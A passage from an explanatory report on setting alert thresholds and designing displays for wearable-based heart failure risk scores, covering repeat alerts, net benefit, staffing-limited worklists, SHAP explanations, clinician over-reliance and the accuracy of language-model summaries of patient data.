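|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random, as from a loose strap | 16 | 3% | 4 hours |
| In runs of 14 days, as from a wrong baseline | 1.9 | 24% | 28 minutes |

When false alerts are scattered, silencing a patient's alerts for 14 days after each one removes nearly nine in ten true alerts, because most of them are repeats. It removes only about a fifth of false alerts, because most well patients would not have had another in that time. Staff have fewer alerts to handle, but the share that are true drops from 18% to 3%. For about 8% of deteriorations, the silence after a false alert would also last through the entire warning window. The system can reduce that risk by sending a new alert if the score rises sharply during the silence.

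For scattered errors, it works better to wait for a second day above the threshold before alerting. If the errors were completely random, this rule would cut false alerts from 20 a day to fewer than one, but alerts would come a day later. Real errors will fall somewhere between the two extremes. A developer can find out where by running the score on old data and counting the alerts each patient would have triggered.

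HeartLogic ends an alert only when the index falls below 6, so a patient whose index hovers around the alert threshold of 16 does not trigger a new alert every few days. Llewellyn, Goode and colleagues followed 212 patients in Liverpool for a year (*Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm*, 2025). One of the researchers worked for Boston Scientific.

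The patients spent 9% of the time in alert. Among 1,000 such patients, about 90 would be in alert on any given day, but fewer than three would enter alert that day. Weekly reminders added a lot of work, turning 197 alerts into 957 transmissions. Staff spent 257 hours on the service, or about 16 minutes per transmission. They waited until an alert was a week old before acting on it, and 27 of the 197 ended before then.

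Repeat alerts also make published predictive values hard to compare. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, tested a model that predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest in a children's intensive care unit. The model scored each child every half hour for 90 days, with 12 hours of silence after an alert, and staff did not see the results. The predictive value was 12% when counted by admission and 4% when counted by alert. The 4% figure is closer to what a nurse answering the alerts would experience.

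### What the area under the curve leaves out

Developers usually report the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. A clinic cannot use it alone to predict how many alerts to expect, because it depends on neither the event rate nor the chosen threshold. *Implementation of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Trials* (Romano, Scimeca Odorico and Curcio, 2026) describes a Fitbit-based model with an AUROC of 0.95 for heart failure admissions. Few of the people studied were admitted, so even this model could produce mostly false alerts.

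The score with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) compares two sample scores for hospital wards where about 2% of patients deteriorate each day.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | 85% | 70% |
| Share of alerts that are true | 11% | 30% |
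| Alerts per 100 patients a day | 16 | 6 |

Staff will find more deteriorating patients with score A if they can respond to all 16 alerts. But its predictive value never exceeds 11% at any threshold, so a ward with time for six assessments a day would find fewer than one such patient a day. With score B, the same staff would find one or two. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many alerts for any ward to use.

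Statisticians disagree about whether this makes the AUROC misleading. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, say it does not, even for rare events, because the AUROC only measures how well a model separates two groups. They recommend reporting it alongside calibration and clinical usefulness. But they agree that no AUROC value makes a model "useful", so the dispute makes little difference to a buyer.

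They also warn against choosing the threshold with a purely statistical rule. A common one maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This gives equal weight to the percentage of ill patients missed and the percentage of well patients falsely flagged. In the imaginary clinic, the original setting has a Youden index of 0.78. A lower threshold with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would score higher, at 0.80, but produce 104 alerts a day, or 26 hours of work.

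Comparing how many events each model catches at the same number of alerts is more useful. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) used past records to compare P-WIN with the unit's older rule-based tool in this way. At 0.10 alerts per patient per day, P-WIN warned of 66% of emergencies and the older tool warned of 38%. To catch 38% of emergencies, P-WIN needed a third as many alerts as the older tool.

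### Net benefit and decision curves

Counting alerts shows how much staff time a threshold requires, but not whether finding those patients justifies the time. Net benefit puts true and false alerts on one scale. It depends on the threshold probability, p, the lowest risk at which a clinician would think it right to act.

Net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

N is the number of patients. The last term, p / (1 − p), is the weight of one false alert. A clinician who would act at a risk of 10% weights each false alert at 0.10 / 0.90, or one-ninth. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain that this clinician considers missing a case nine times as bad as acting unnecessarily.

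Suppose the imaginary clinic's nurses think a call is worthwhile at a risk of 5%, which makes each false alert count for 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. For the original setting on an average day, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is:

4.38 − 19.9 × 1/19 = 3.3

The alerts are therefore worth as much as finding 3.3 patients in a warning window and raising no false alarms. The next table gives the same calculation for the other settings and for a nurse who would call only when the risk is at least 10%.

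| Setting | Net benefit if a call is worthwhile at 5% risk | Net benefit if a call is worthwhile at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Noisier data | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Higher threshold | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Call nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Call everyone | −47 | −105 |

The original threshold is best at 5% and the higher one at 10%. With noisier data, the cautious nurse would do better to ignore the score. These figures cover a single day and count each patient once. Over a longer period, the clinic should also count each deterioration only once, or eight alerts about the same patient would count as eight successes.

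A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of threshold probabilities, with one line for each model, one for treating everyone and one for treating nobody. The reader looks for the highest line across the range that clinicians consider reasonable. The lines for the original setting and the higher threshold would cross at about 7%.

The range matters because clinicians disagree about where to set the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues report that doctors from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% when asked how likely ovarian cancer must be to justify more extensive surgery.

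The effect of the treatment helps narrow the range. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. At a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so doctors should not give it below that risk. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the minimum would be 5%. By the same logic, an alert that leads only to a phone call can have a lower threshold than one that leads straight to a higher diuretic dose.

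Net benefit also reflects poor calibration, which the AUROC misses because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Developers still often leave out decision curves. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for cardiac surgery, found that the curves are still uncommon in that field.

### A fixed threshold or a daily worklist

The usual calculation of net benefit assumes that staff act on every alert. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) use "realized net benefit" for the benefit that remains when capacity is limited. In one of their examples, an intensive care unit has only three free beds, so if a model correctly identifies more than three patients, only three of them can benefit. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false alarm then subtracts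 more from the net benefit.

Suppose the imaginary clinic has two hours a day, enough for eight alerts. If it keeps the original setting and staff work through the 24 alerts in the order they arrive until the two hours run out, they will reach about 1.4 of the patients in a warning window, and the net benefit at a 5% threshold probability will fall from 3.3 to 1.1. If staff rank patients by score and call the top eight, they will reach about 3.2 of the patients in a warning window, because those eight are nearly the same patients that the higher threshold would flag.

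This kind of worklist fixes the workload and lets the threshold vary. Its weakness is that the eighth patient may have only a 2% risk on a quiet day, which makes the call a waste of time. In a flu outbreak, the eighth patient may have a 30% risk, and the ninth may need a call too. A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness because the workload varies instead.

Staff can call patients in order of risk, starting with the highest, until they run out of time or reach the risk below which a call is not worthwhile. Patients above a second, much higher threshold get a call the same day, even if someone has to stay late or postpone other work.

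Limited capacity can change which model is better, because only the top of the ranking matters when staff can see few patients. The day a prediction becomes available also matters. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) simulated a clinician who sees the eight highest-risk surgical patients each working day. The simulation used records of 19,331 admissions to a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which led to an emergency readmission within 30 days. The table shows how many of the 969 patients the clinician would have seen before they went home.

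| Model | AUROC | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL score | 0.72 | 86 | 173 | 437 |
| LACE score | 0.74 | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| Machine learning without laboratory results | 0.73 | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| Machine learning with laboratory results | 0.85 | 258 | 423 | 672 |

LACE has a slightly higher AUROC than the machine-learning model without laboratory results, but on a Monday-only schedule it finds 41% fewer patients. LACE and HOSPITAL can score a patient only on the day of discharge, so a clinician who works only on Mondays cannot use them for patients discharged on other days. The machine-learning models can score patients from the end of surgery.

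The advantage of the best model also shrinks as staffing grows. Adding laboratory results to the machine learning model helps it find 66% more patients on the Monday schedule, but only 34% more on the five-day schedule. A clinic with very little staff time therefore benefits most from a better model.

### A cheap check before the clinician's alert

Besides raising the threshold, a clinic can reduce the number of alerts that reach a nurse by having a technician or an automatic message check each one first. Suppose a technician at the imaginary clinic spends three minutes checking each alert for loose straps, software updates and recent drug changes, and this removes 70% of the false alerts and 5% of the true ones.

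| | Nurse's alerts a day | Share true | Sensitivity | Nurse time a day | Technician time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting, no check | 24.3 | 18% | 80% | 6.1 hours | None |
| Original setting with check | 10.1 | 41% | 76% | 2.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Higher threshold, no check | 8.3 | 40% | 60% | 2.1 hours | None |

The check keeps nearly all of the original sensitivity and takes about half an hour more of the nurse's time than the higher threshold does. This works only if the check uses information that the score lacks, because a technician who looked at the same graphs and dismissed the lower scores would just be applying a higher threshold by hand.

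*Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes a working system in which technicians at a central site review each alert from patients' wearable sensors and dismiss about half. A nurse in a remote intensive care centre reviews the rest, and either tells the bedside nurse or calls the emergency team. The technicians roughly halve the number of alerts the remote nurse has to review, but a clinic copying the design would also have to check what happened to the patients whose alerts its technicians dismissed.

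Software can do the first check as well. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes adding a language model to a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The language model searches a patient's notes for other conditions that could explain the score, but only when the score is close to the threshold. This reduced false alarms without running the language model on every patient.

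*Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (Van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) reports that software at a home blood pressure service in Rotterdam handled 79% of 17,293 alerts without a nurse. But 86% of the alerts it handled were about late or missing measurements, so the 79% figure is little guide to how many clinical warnings software can handle safely.

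An automatic text message asking patients about symptoms is a first check that costs almost nothing, and the answers are safer for deciding whom to call first than for dismissing alerts. Dismissing an early warning because a patient reports no symptoms can do harm. In MANAGE-HF, this rule would have dismissed the first alert for 36% of patients. A slow check also uses up lead time, so it needs a deadline after which the alert goes to the nurse anyway.

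### Thresholds that differ by patient

If a score is well calibrated, patients at higher risk already get higher probabilities and do not need a separate threshold. A different threshold makes sense when the consequences of acting differ. Extra diuretics are more dangerous for someone with poor kidney function, so the clinic might require a higher risk before it increases that patient's dose.

Timing can also justify different alert settings. The cancer teams in *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* noticed many pain alerts on the day after surgery, when pain is normal, so they switched off alerts from certain questions for the first two to three days.

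Setting a different threshold for each group is a weaker remedy when the model works less well in one of them. Romano and colleagues describe a model that predicted heart failure from ECGs less accurately in younger African American women. Separate thresholds only partly reduced the disparity. If the model understates a group's risk, correcting its calibration is better than changing the threshold, because clinicians will see the risk score as well as the alert.

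The Rotterdam service reviewed the patients who sent the most alerts. Of 174 patients, 25 accounted for 45% of the nurses' work, and staff made changes for 13 of them. Three needed new thresholds, for instance because the doctor had accepted a higher blood pressure in a patient who could not tolerate the drugs. These thresholds would have prevented 265 alerts. Three others needed better instructions for measuring, and seven left the programme for ordinary appointments because they could not manage the technology or the schedule.

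A patient may also trigger many alerts because they are very ill. A clinic that raises someone's threshold should therefore record the medical reason and set a date to review it.

### The cost of missed cases

Van Steenkiste and colleagues also estimated the effect of raising the thresholds for everyone. Moving the alert for diastolic pressure, the lower of the two blood pressure numbers, from 105 to 110 would have removed 47% of those alerts. That includes between about 120 and 160 of the 297 diastolic alerts that had led to a clinical action; the number is uncertain because the published figures are not fully consistent. They describe the clinical consequences as limited. Some of those patients would have triggered another alert later, and some of the actions were only phone calls or messages, but the loss is too large to ignore.

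A clinic can estimate the staff cost of catching each case that a higher threshold would miss. Suppose the imaginary clinic's model misses the same patients on every day of their warning windows. It then misses 40 of the 200 deteriorations a year at the original threshold and 80 at the higher one. Catching the extra 40 takes four more staff hours a day, or about 37 hours per case. At the $52.71 an hour that Katapadi and colleagues used, each extra case costs about $1,900 to catch.

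If acting on an alert prevents one deterioration in ten, the clinic pays about $19,000 for each deterioration it prevents. Suppressing repeat alerts could greatly reduce this cost, and a less effective treatment would increase it. The readmissions in the study by Mišić and colleagues cost about $14,500 each, so savings on hospital care alone might not cover the cost of staff. A clinic may still decide that sparing a patient the illness is worth the extra cost.

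### Does fitting alerts to staffing hide unmet need?

Raising the alert threshold to match the staff available can hide a staff shortage and make the service look safe. The dashboard shows that nurses answered every alert on time but omits the patients who would have triggered alerts at a lower threshold, so a manager who sees only the dashboard has no reason to hire more staff.

The objection is sound, but sending more alerts than staff can answer does not meet the need either. In the example with two hours a day, nurses who worked through 24 unranked alerts reached fewer than half as many patients in danger as nurses who called the top eight. The clinic can limit alerts to the number its staff can answer and still measure the need if it records both the risk at which a call is worthwhile and the risk at which staff ran out of time that day.

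If the imaginary clinic considers the original threshold clinically right but has enough staff time only for the higher one, about 16 patients a day score between the two, and one of them is in a warning window. These patients are the unmet need. A monthly report can give their number and how many of them later deteriorated.

With those records, a clinic can estimate what more staff would achieve. In the Los Angeles simulation, a clinician using the best model visited 27% of the patients who were later readmitted when working one day a week, 44% when working two days and 69% when working five. Assuming that each visit to such a patient had a 10% chance of preventing the readmission, Mišić and colleagues estimated a net saving, over a little more than two years, of about $302,000 with one day a week, $469,000 with two and $524,000 with five. Going from two days to five added only about $55,000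 to the saving, but the clinician reached 249 more patients who would be readmitted.

Such a report covers only patients who have a score. Patients stop generating alerts when they stop wearing the watch or leave the programme, as seven people did in Rotterdam, so the clinic has to count them separately.

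## Displaying the score, its reasons and its uncertainty

When the risk score of the woman with heart failure crosses the clinic's threshold, a nurse opens her record and has to decide what to do. The screen may show her risk as a percentage, a colour or a rank in a list, with or without the readings behind it. Several research teams have designed such screens with clinicians. In most of their studies, the teams asked fewer than 20 clinicians which display they liked, rather than testing which one led to better decisions. None of the studies compared a percentage with a colour code, or a score with and without its margin of error. Designers have to make those choices by considering which mistakes each format is likely to cause.

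### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians mostly ask for less data. In *Designing a Clinician-Centered Wearable Data Dashboard (CarePortal)* (Sadhu, 2023), eight clinicians who practise behaviour therapy preferred a daily heart rate to a continuous trace and wanted to see how it changed over several days.

Nossa, Lopalco and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical perspectives on wearable devices for pediatric cyanotic congenital heart disease*, surveyed 17 people, mostly children's heart specialists, about a sensor for children whose heart defects lower the oxygen in their blood. Respondents strongly supported alerts when a reading crossed a threshold, and summaries of changes over time, rather than a continuous stream of data. The sensor was still at an early stage of development, so respondents were describing what they expected to want.

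In Bartel, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Clinician Perspectives on Integrating Mobile Sensor Data Into Cancer Care*, 11 of 13 cancer clinicians wanted to know about low blood oxygen, a high resting heart rate, a raised temperature, and falls or near falls. They were less interested in sleep and activity. All 13 said it would be at least moderately helpful to have guidance on interpreting the data, a colleague to monitor it, and access to it in the medical record.

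Bartel and colleagues also tested whether seeing the data changed what these clinicians would do. They described three real patients who had developed complications during chemotherapy. The clinicians rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to send each patient to the emergency department, then rated again after seeing graphs of the patient's heart rate, walking speed and steps. The median change in rating was zero in all three cases.

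In the first case, four clinicians became more likely to send the patient to hospital, four became less likely and four did not change their rating (one answer was missing). The same graphs moved clinicians in opposite directions, which is a good reason to state on the screen what a change might mean. Yet in each case 9 or 10 of the 13 said the data had affected their decision or confidence. Only asking clinicians whether the graphs helped would have missed how little their recommendations changed overall. However, the graphs were shown without a risk score, and 13 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

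### A percentage, a category or a rank

The table shows four ways to present the woman's score.

| Format | What the nurse sees | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 18% risk of a heart failure admission within 30 days | The nurse can weigh it against the harms of treatment | It misleads if the model is poorly calibrated |
| Frequency | Of 100 patients like her, 18 will go into hospital within 30 days | It makes clear that 82 will not | It takes longer to read |
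| Category | High risk | The nurse can read it at a glance | Patients at 16% and 60% look the same, while those at 14% and 16% look different |
| Rank | 5th of 1,000 patients | It shows whom to call first | It changes when other patients get better or worse |

A patient's risk rank belongs on a worklist, where the nurse is choosing between patients, but it can mislead her once she has opened one patient's record. In a flu outbreak, a patient could drop from 5th to 40th because other patients' risks rose, even though the patient's own risk stayed at 18%.

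Risk categories work best when each corresponds to an action. A nurse who sees "call today" or "review at the next visit" knows what to do, whereas two nurses may interpret "high" or "medium" differently. The display can also show the percentage beside the category, so the nurse can see whether the patient only just crossed the threshold. An obstetrician who tried one system preferred explicit risks at particular weeks of pregnancy to general advice.

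Whatever the format, the screen should name the predicted event and the time period. Otherwise, a nurse may mistake "18%" for the chance of death or for an index such as HeartLogic's. The screen should also leave out decimal places, since "18.03%" implies a precision that no such model has.

### A single score or a trend

If a display shows only the current score, clinicians cannot distinguish a patient whose risk has risen from 10% to 18% in two weeks from one whose risk has fallen from 30% to 18% since their last dose change, although the two call for different responses.

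The best evidence on trends comes from AICare, which Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) describe in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. AICare uses hospital records rather than wearable data to predict death within a year in patients on long-term dialysis, and premature birth in women expecting more than one baby. Clinicians who advised on the design rejected a single static score because it didn't show how the patient had reached that point. The finished screen has four parts: a graph of the patient's predicted risk at each visit, a list of the readings that most influenced the prediction, written advice from a language model, and a comparison with other patients.

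Sixteen doctors, nurses and trainees at three hospital departments rated how useful each part was, from 0 to 100. The risk graph scored highest, averaging 83, and one nurse called a trend "far more valuable than a single score". The list of readings scored 81, the written advice 78 and the comparison with other patients 77. These differences are small for 16 people, so the order could easily change in another group.

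Clinicians could overlay several laboratory results on the risk curve, and four of them criticised the combined graph with words such as "messy" and "too narrow". A screen for quick reviews should therefore plot the risk alone and add other lines only when someone asks for them.

A graph of the risk score over time should use the same vertical axis for every patient, because an axis that adjusts to each patient's data can make a rise from 2% to 4% look like an emergency. The graph should also mark the date of any new watch or software update.

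### The patient's usual range or the population's

The woman's night-time heart rate of 78 is normal for an adult but far above her own average of 66. If the screen showed only the population's range, the nurse might wonder why the system had sent an alert. Showing "78, usually 60 to 72" lets the nurse see the reason quickly. This range is her average plus or minus two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of her nights when she is stable.

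One doctor in the study by Bartel and colleagues worried that an unusual reading may be "natural variation" for that patient. Showing a personal range also helps with this, but a baseline can be wrong, so the screen still needs to flag any reading that would be abnormal in anyone.

AICare compared a patient with similar patients using graphs of how a laboratory result related to risk across 100 others. Some clinicians liked the graphs for judging what counts as a safe value, but one obstetrician thought they had a "high learning curve" and would mainly suit engineers checking the model. They probably belong in a separate view for research and training.

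### How software calculates the reasons

Many systems list the readings that raised or lowered a score. One common method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), assigns each reading a share of the difference between a starting risk and the final risk. In the earlier example, the woman's starting risk was 10%, and the model multiplied her odds of admission by 1.5 for her heart rate, 1.2 for her weight gain and 1.1 for her fall in steps.

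The effect of each reading, in percentage points, depends on the order in which the software adds the readings. If heart rate comes first, it raises her risk by 4.3 points, from 10% to 14.3%. If it comes last, it raises her risk by 5.2 points, from 12.8% to 18%. SHAP averages the effect over all six possible orders.

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting risk from the health record | 10.0% |
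| Night heart rate above her baseline | +4.8 points |
| Weight gain | +2.1 points |
| Fewer steps | +1.1 points |
| Final risk | 18.0% |

These contributions show how the model calculated her score, not what caused her illness. Retained fluid could have caused all three changes. A drug that slowed her heart would remove the largest reason from the list and lower her score without removing the fluid.

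Knowing the reasons for a score helps clinicians choose a response. A score driven by weight gain suggests extra fluid, while one driven by a fast pulse and a fever suggests an infection. In *CardioAI*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) show the reasons on the same screen as the risk score and a summary of the patient's data. Their system monitors patients for heart damage caused by cancer treatment, using a wearable and a voice assistant that asks about symptoms. They designed it with 11 clinicians, and four experts who tried it said it reduced their mental workload. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because only four people tried the system and the study had no comparison screen.

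Reasons can also expose a faulty model. A senior kidney doctor lost trust in AICare when it gave weight to a laboratory result she thought irrelevant in that patient. Another noticed that the written advice listed digestive disease as a risk factor, although the record showed the patient did not have it. Both could spot the problem because the reason made no medical sense.

### When a reason makes a wrong score convincing

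An error is much harder to spot when it comes with a sensible-looking reason. Suppose the woman's strap was loose and her real heart rate was still 66. Her risk would be 12.8%, below the clinic's threshold of 15%. But the screen would show 18% and give "night heart rate above baseline" as the main reason, which is what a nurse would expect in worsening heart failure. If the screen showed only the 18%, the nurse might look for an explanation and find the bad reading, but she has less reason to look when the screen already gives one.

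Over-reliance means following a score when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues in which inexperienced clinicians often followed incorrect AI advice even though they said they were sceptical of it. Zhu and colleagues also cite studies in which lists of influential readings failed to improve decisions, because the lists gave people more to think about without helping them detect errors.

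The AICare trial shows in more detail how experience matters. Each of the 16 participants assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. Timings and screen recordings were available for 12 participants, and accuracy data for the eight at one hospital.

| | Senior clinicians | Junior clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patient, plain records | 114 seconds | 111 seconds |
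| Time per patient, AICare | 132 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Points inspected on the risk graph (average count) | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Correct assessments, plain records | 56% | 73% |
| Correct assessments, AICare | 80% | 60% |

Senior clinicians checked the system's work. They inspected more points on the graph than junior clinicians did, looked further down the list of reasons and moved more often between past and current values, all statistically significant differences. Junior clinicians used the screen to organise their thinking, and one said that he would look first at the overall risk curve. Junior clinicians seem to have worked faster and less accurately with AICare, but neither difference was significant.

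The numbers in the last column are too small to prove that juniors relied on the AI too much. Three juniors assessed five patients each way, so the fall from 73% to 60% is from 11 correct answers out of 15 to nine. The AI was right about 80% of the test cases, so juniors who copied it would probably have done better than 60%. The label "junior" is also uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues define juniors as people with up to five years' experience but list only one such participant at that hospital. The other two were perhaps junior by role.

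A proper test of over-reliance would show clinicians the same wrong scores with and without reasons, and count how many follow them. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included patients for whom the AI was wrong, but they report accuracy only for right and wrong predictions together. Clinicians' confidence rose significantly, from 3.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, while their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Clinicians who become more confident without becoming more accurate are at risk of over-reliance, although this trial did not show that it occurred.

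Designers can make a bad reading easier to notice by showing the evidence beside each reason. In this case, a note that the watch had poor skin contact would help the nurse more than another decimal place on the contribution. Designers could also have the nurse record her own judgement before she sees the score. That forces her to think, but it takes time for every patient, so it suits training and difficult cases better than a daily worklist.

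### Showing missing data

A line on a graph can hide missing data. AICare's software fills some gaps with the last recorded value, a common method in research. On a graph, the repeated value appears as a flat line, which makes the patient look stable. One obstetrician became sceptical of AICare's predictions because of how it filled in missing values. Her concern was justified, and a screen for wearable data should show how gaps were filled without clinicians having to ask.

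The simplest way to show missing data is to leave a gap in the graph and give a count beside it, such as "6 of 7 nights recorded". An overall percentage of completeness would be less useful, because the watch might have recorded most of the week but missed every night, and this score depends on the nights.

### Showing uncertainty

The woman's 18% risk already reflects uncertainty about what will happen to her, and a range around it, such as 12% to 26%, shows how uncertain the estimate itself is. The estimate is uncertain partly because the developer checked the model on a limited number of patients. If 50 of them had scores near 20% and ten of those 50 were admitted to hospital, the true risk in that group could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. With 500 patients and 100 admissions, the range would narrow to between 17% and 24%.

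Showing the range is honest, and it may stop a nurse from treating 16% and 14% as very different. But if the range runs from 11% to 33% and the threshold is 15%, the range alone can leave her unable to decide whether to call. She may also think that the woman's risk is moving between the two figures. The clinicians in these studies were not shown such a display, and the designers of one system say that their system does not measure uncertainty.

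A more practical option is to show how much the score depends on its most doubtful reading. From "At her usual heart rate, her risk would be 13%", the nurse can see that the alert depends on one measurement, which she should check. The full range can go in the details. Nobody has tested this wording, so a clinic should try it on its own staff first.

### Suggesting an action

Clinicians disliked suggested actions that were generic or that took over the part of the job requiring their training. One chief physician called AICare's existing advice "boilerplate", and exercise specialists in another study said that AI should not prescribe exercise. But AICare's users wanted future versions to recommend specific tests and link them to guidelines.

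Both complaints are easier to avoid if the action comes from the clinic's own specification, which its doctors have already approved. The software then selects a written rule instead of composing new advice for each patient. The rule can include a dose, its exceptions and who may prescribe it, and it stays the same from day to day.

The tone of advice may need to differ between users. Zhu and colleagues report that, in research by Calisto and colleagues, junior clinicians benefited from assertive advice, while experts preferred suggestions. A single wording such as "Suggested: call today" is probably a fair compromise because it is clear enough for a new nurse and still leaves room to disagree.

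### Summaries written by language models

A language model can turn months of readings into a few sentences. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. Sixteen specialists in heart rehabilitation and exercise received a year of data on physical activity, sitting time, blood pressure and sleep for each of six invented patients. Each specialist reviewed three patients using charts alone and three using the same charts with summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They adjusted a draft exercise plan for each patient, which took about five to seven minutes per patient.

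Fifteen of the 16 participants said that the summaries reduced information overload or helped them understand the data. But average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 24.5 with summaries and 27.4 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confidence in the finished plan was almost the same (4.4 and 4.3 out of 5). The lack of a strict time limit may have hidden some of the benefit, and the study did not measure whether the plans were better.

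Trust in the summaries averaged 4.3 out of 5, and specialists who trusted a summary more were also more confident in their plan. Trust may have encouraged them to rely on the summary, but an easy case could also have raised both ratings. The interviews provide clearer evidence of reliance, because several specialists described reading the summary first and then looking at the charts to confirm it. This saves time but makes it easier to overlook anything the summary leaves out.

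### How accurate the summaries were

Pakianathan and colleagues also generated 35 summaries and compared 184 averages in them with the correct values.

| Measure | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of moderate activity | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Minutes of vigorous activity | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Sitting time | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Upper blood pressure number | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Lower blood pressure number | 0.4% | 0.2% |
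| Sleep duration | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| All measures, including sleep quality | 4.0% | 0.5% |

For activity, the average error was about five times the median, because most of the figures were close and a few were badly wrong. An error of 10% could turn 155 minutes of moderate activity a week into 140, which is below the World Health Organization's minimum of 150. Someone reading a single summary can't tell whether it contains one of the bad figures.

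A summary can also give correct numbers but interpret them incorrectly. One specialist noticed a summary that assigned a patient a stage of high blood pressure when the readings were outside the cut-offs for it, a mistake that comparing averages would not reveal.

### MIND: short text first, charts on request

Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of such errors in MIND, a dashboard for mental health clinicians, by having ordinary software do much of the arithmetic. MIND combines phone and watch data, questionnaires, clinical notes and transcripts of appointments. The software runs statistical tests for changes in a patient's averages, trends and outliers, and puts the results into sentence templates. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, then selects, combines and rewords these sentences. The model also searches the raw data for additional findings, using a tool to look up exact values.

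Five experts commented on the design as it developed. They found the first version, which consisted mainly of charts, overwhelming, and one explained that clinicians often have only about five minutes to prepare for an appointment. In the final version, each finding is a short statement on a card, and one click opens the charts and passages of notes that support it.

Sixteen other clinicians then used MIND and a plainer dashboard that showed the same information in four separate tabs. They had six minutes with each to review an invented patient. All 16 preferred MIND. On a seven-point scale, they rated it higher for supporting decisions (5.7 versus 4.6) and for saving time (6.3 versus 4.7). They trusted the two dashboards equally (both 5.9), and workload did not differ significantly. Zou and colleagues did not check whether the clinicians understood the patients better. The participants were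 also already keen on AI, averaging 8.1 out of 10 on a scale of attitudes towards it.

AICare reduced workload from 47.5 to 41.6 on a 100-point scale. The GPT-4 Turbo summaries and the cards in MIND did not reduce it, perhaps because they were tested against screens that already had good charts, whereas AICare was tested against plain records without interactive graphs. Clear charts may therefore account for most of the reduction in workload, and text may add little.

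Clinics should not copy the way MIND reports on stable patients. When the statistical tests find no significant change, the software still instructs the language model to write a finding. A separate step asks for at least 15 more and keeps four to six of them. A stable patient therefore still gets a page of findings that appear to be new. In a risk tool, these would cause the same problem as false alerts. The software should be able to report "no important change since the last visit".

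Several clinicians trusted MIND more because they could check the raw data, but some felt no need to do so. One said, "I trust AI fully." A link to the evidence doesn't protect patients if their clinicians don't open it.

### Asking questions in a chat window

The specialists in the study of GPT-4 Turbo also spent about 15 minutes with a chat window, where they could ask for comparisons and new charts. They praised both the chat and the summaries. In under a minute, one specialist had a graph that she lacked the skills to make herself. Another said that his team had long wanted such a tool but could not afford to build it. The averages in the chat's answers were off by 2.7%. One specialist trusted it for simple averages but not for correlations. That distinction is sensible because two readings can rise together by chance in a single patient.

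Chat suits a 20-minute appointment, where the patient's answers raise new questions. It is a poor fit for a nurse working through a list of alerts, who would have to think of the right question each time and might ask a different one than a colleague would. Some specialists were also uneasy about typing personal details into a system without knowing where the details went.

### What newer models change

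GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek models in AICare (V3, R1 and V3.1) are well behind current models, which are much better at arithmetic and can write and run code to calculate an average. Errors of 10% should now be rare. Their prose will also be more specific, which may address the complaint about boilerplate.

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model wrote health summaries for 31 real people using their daily Fitbit data and demographic details such as age and sex. For a second version, it also received predictions, such as whether the person probably had high blood pressure, from a separate model trained on sensor data from five million people. Four clinicians rated the summaries without knowing which version they were reading. The version with predictions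 was rated higher on all five criteria, including relevance and avoidance of harm.

In a third version, the language model received the person's true diagnoses instead of predictions. The clinicians' ratings did not differ significantly between this version and the one with predictions. Narayanswamy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the predictions are about as useful as the true diagnoses. However, some of the predictions must have been wrong, and the clinicians, who saw only the information on the page, may have had no way to tell. Better writing makes a summary of a wrong prediction more persuasive. The summaries were also meant for users of a health app, so the study provides little evidence about decisions in a clinic.

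Newer models do not settle what to leave out, and they cannot recover data from nights when the watch was charging. They may also make over-reliance worse, because a clinician who finds a mistake only every two years will probably stop checking.

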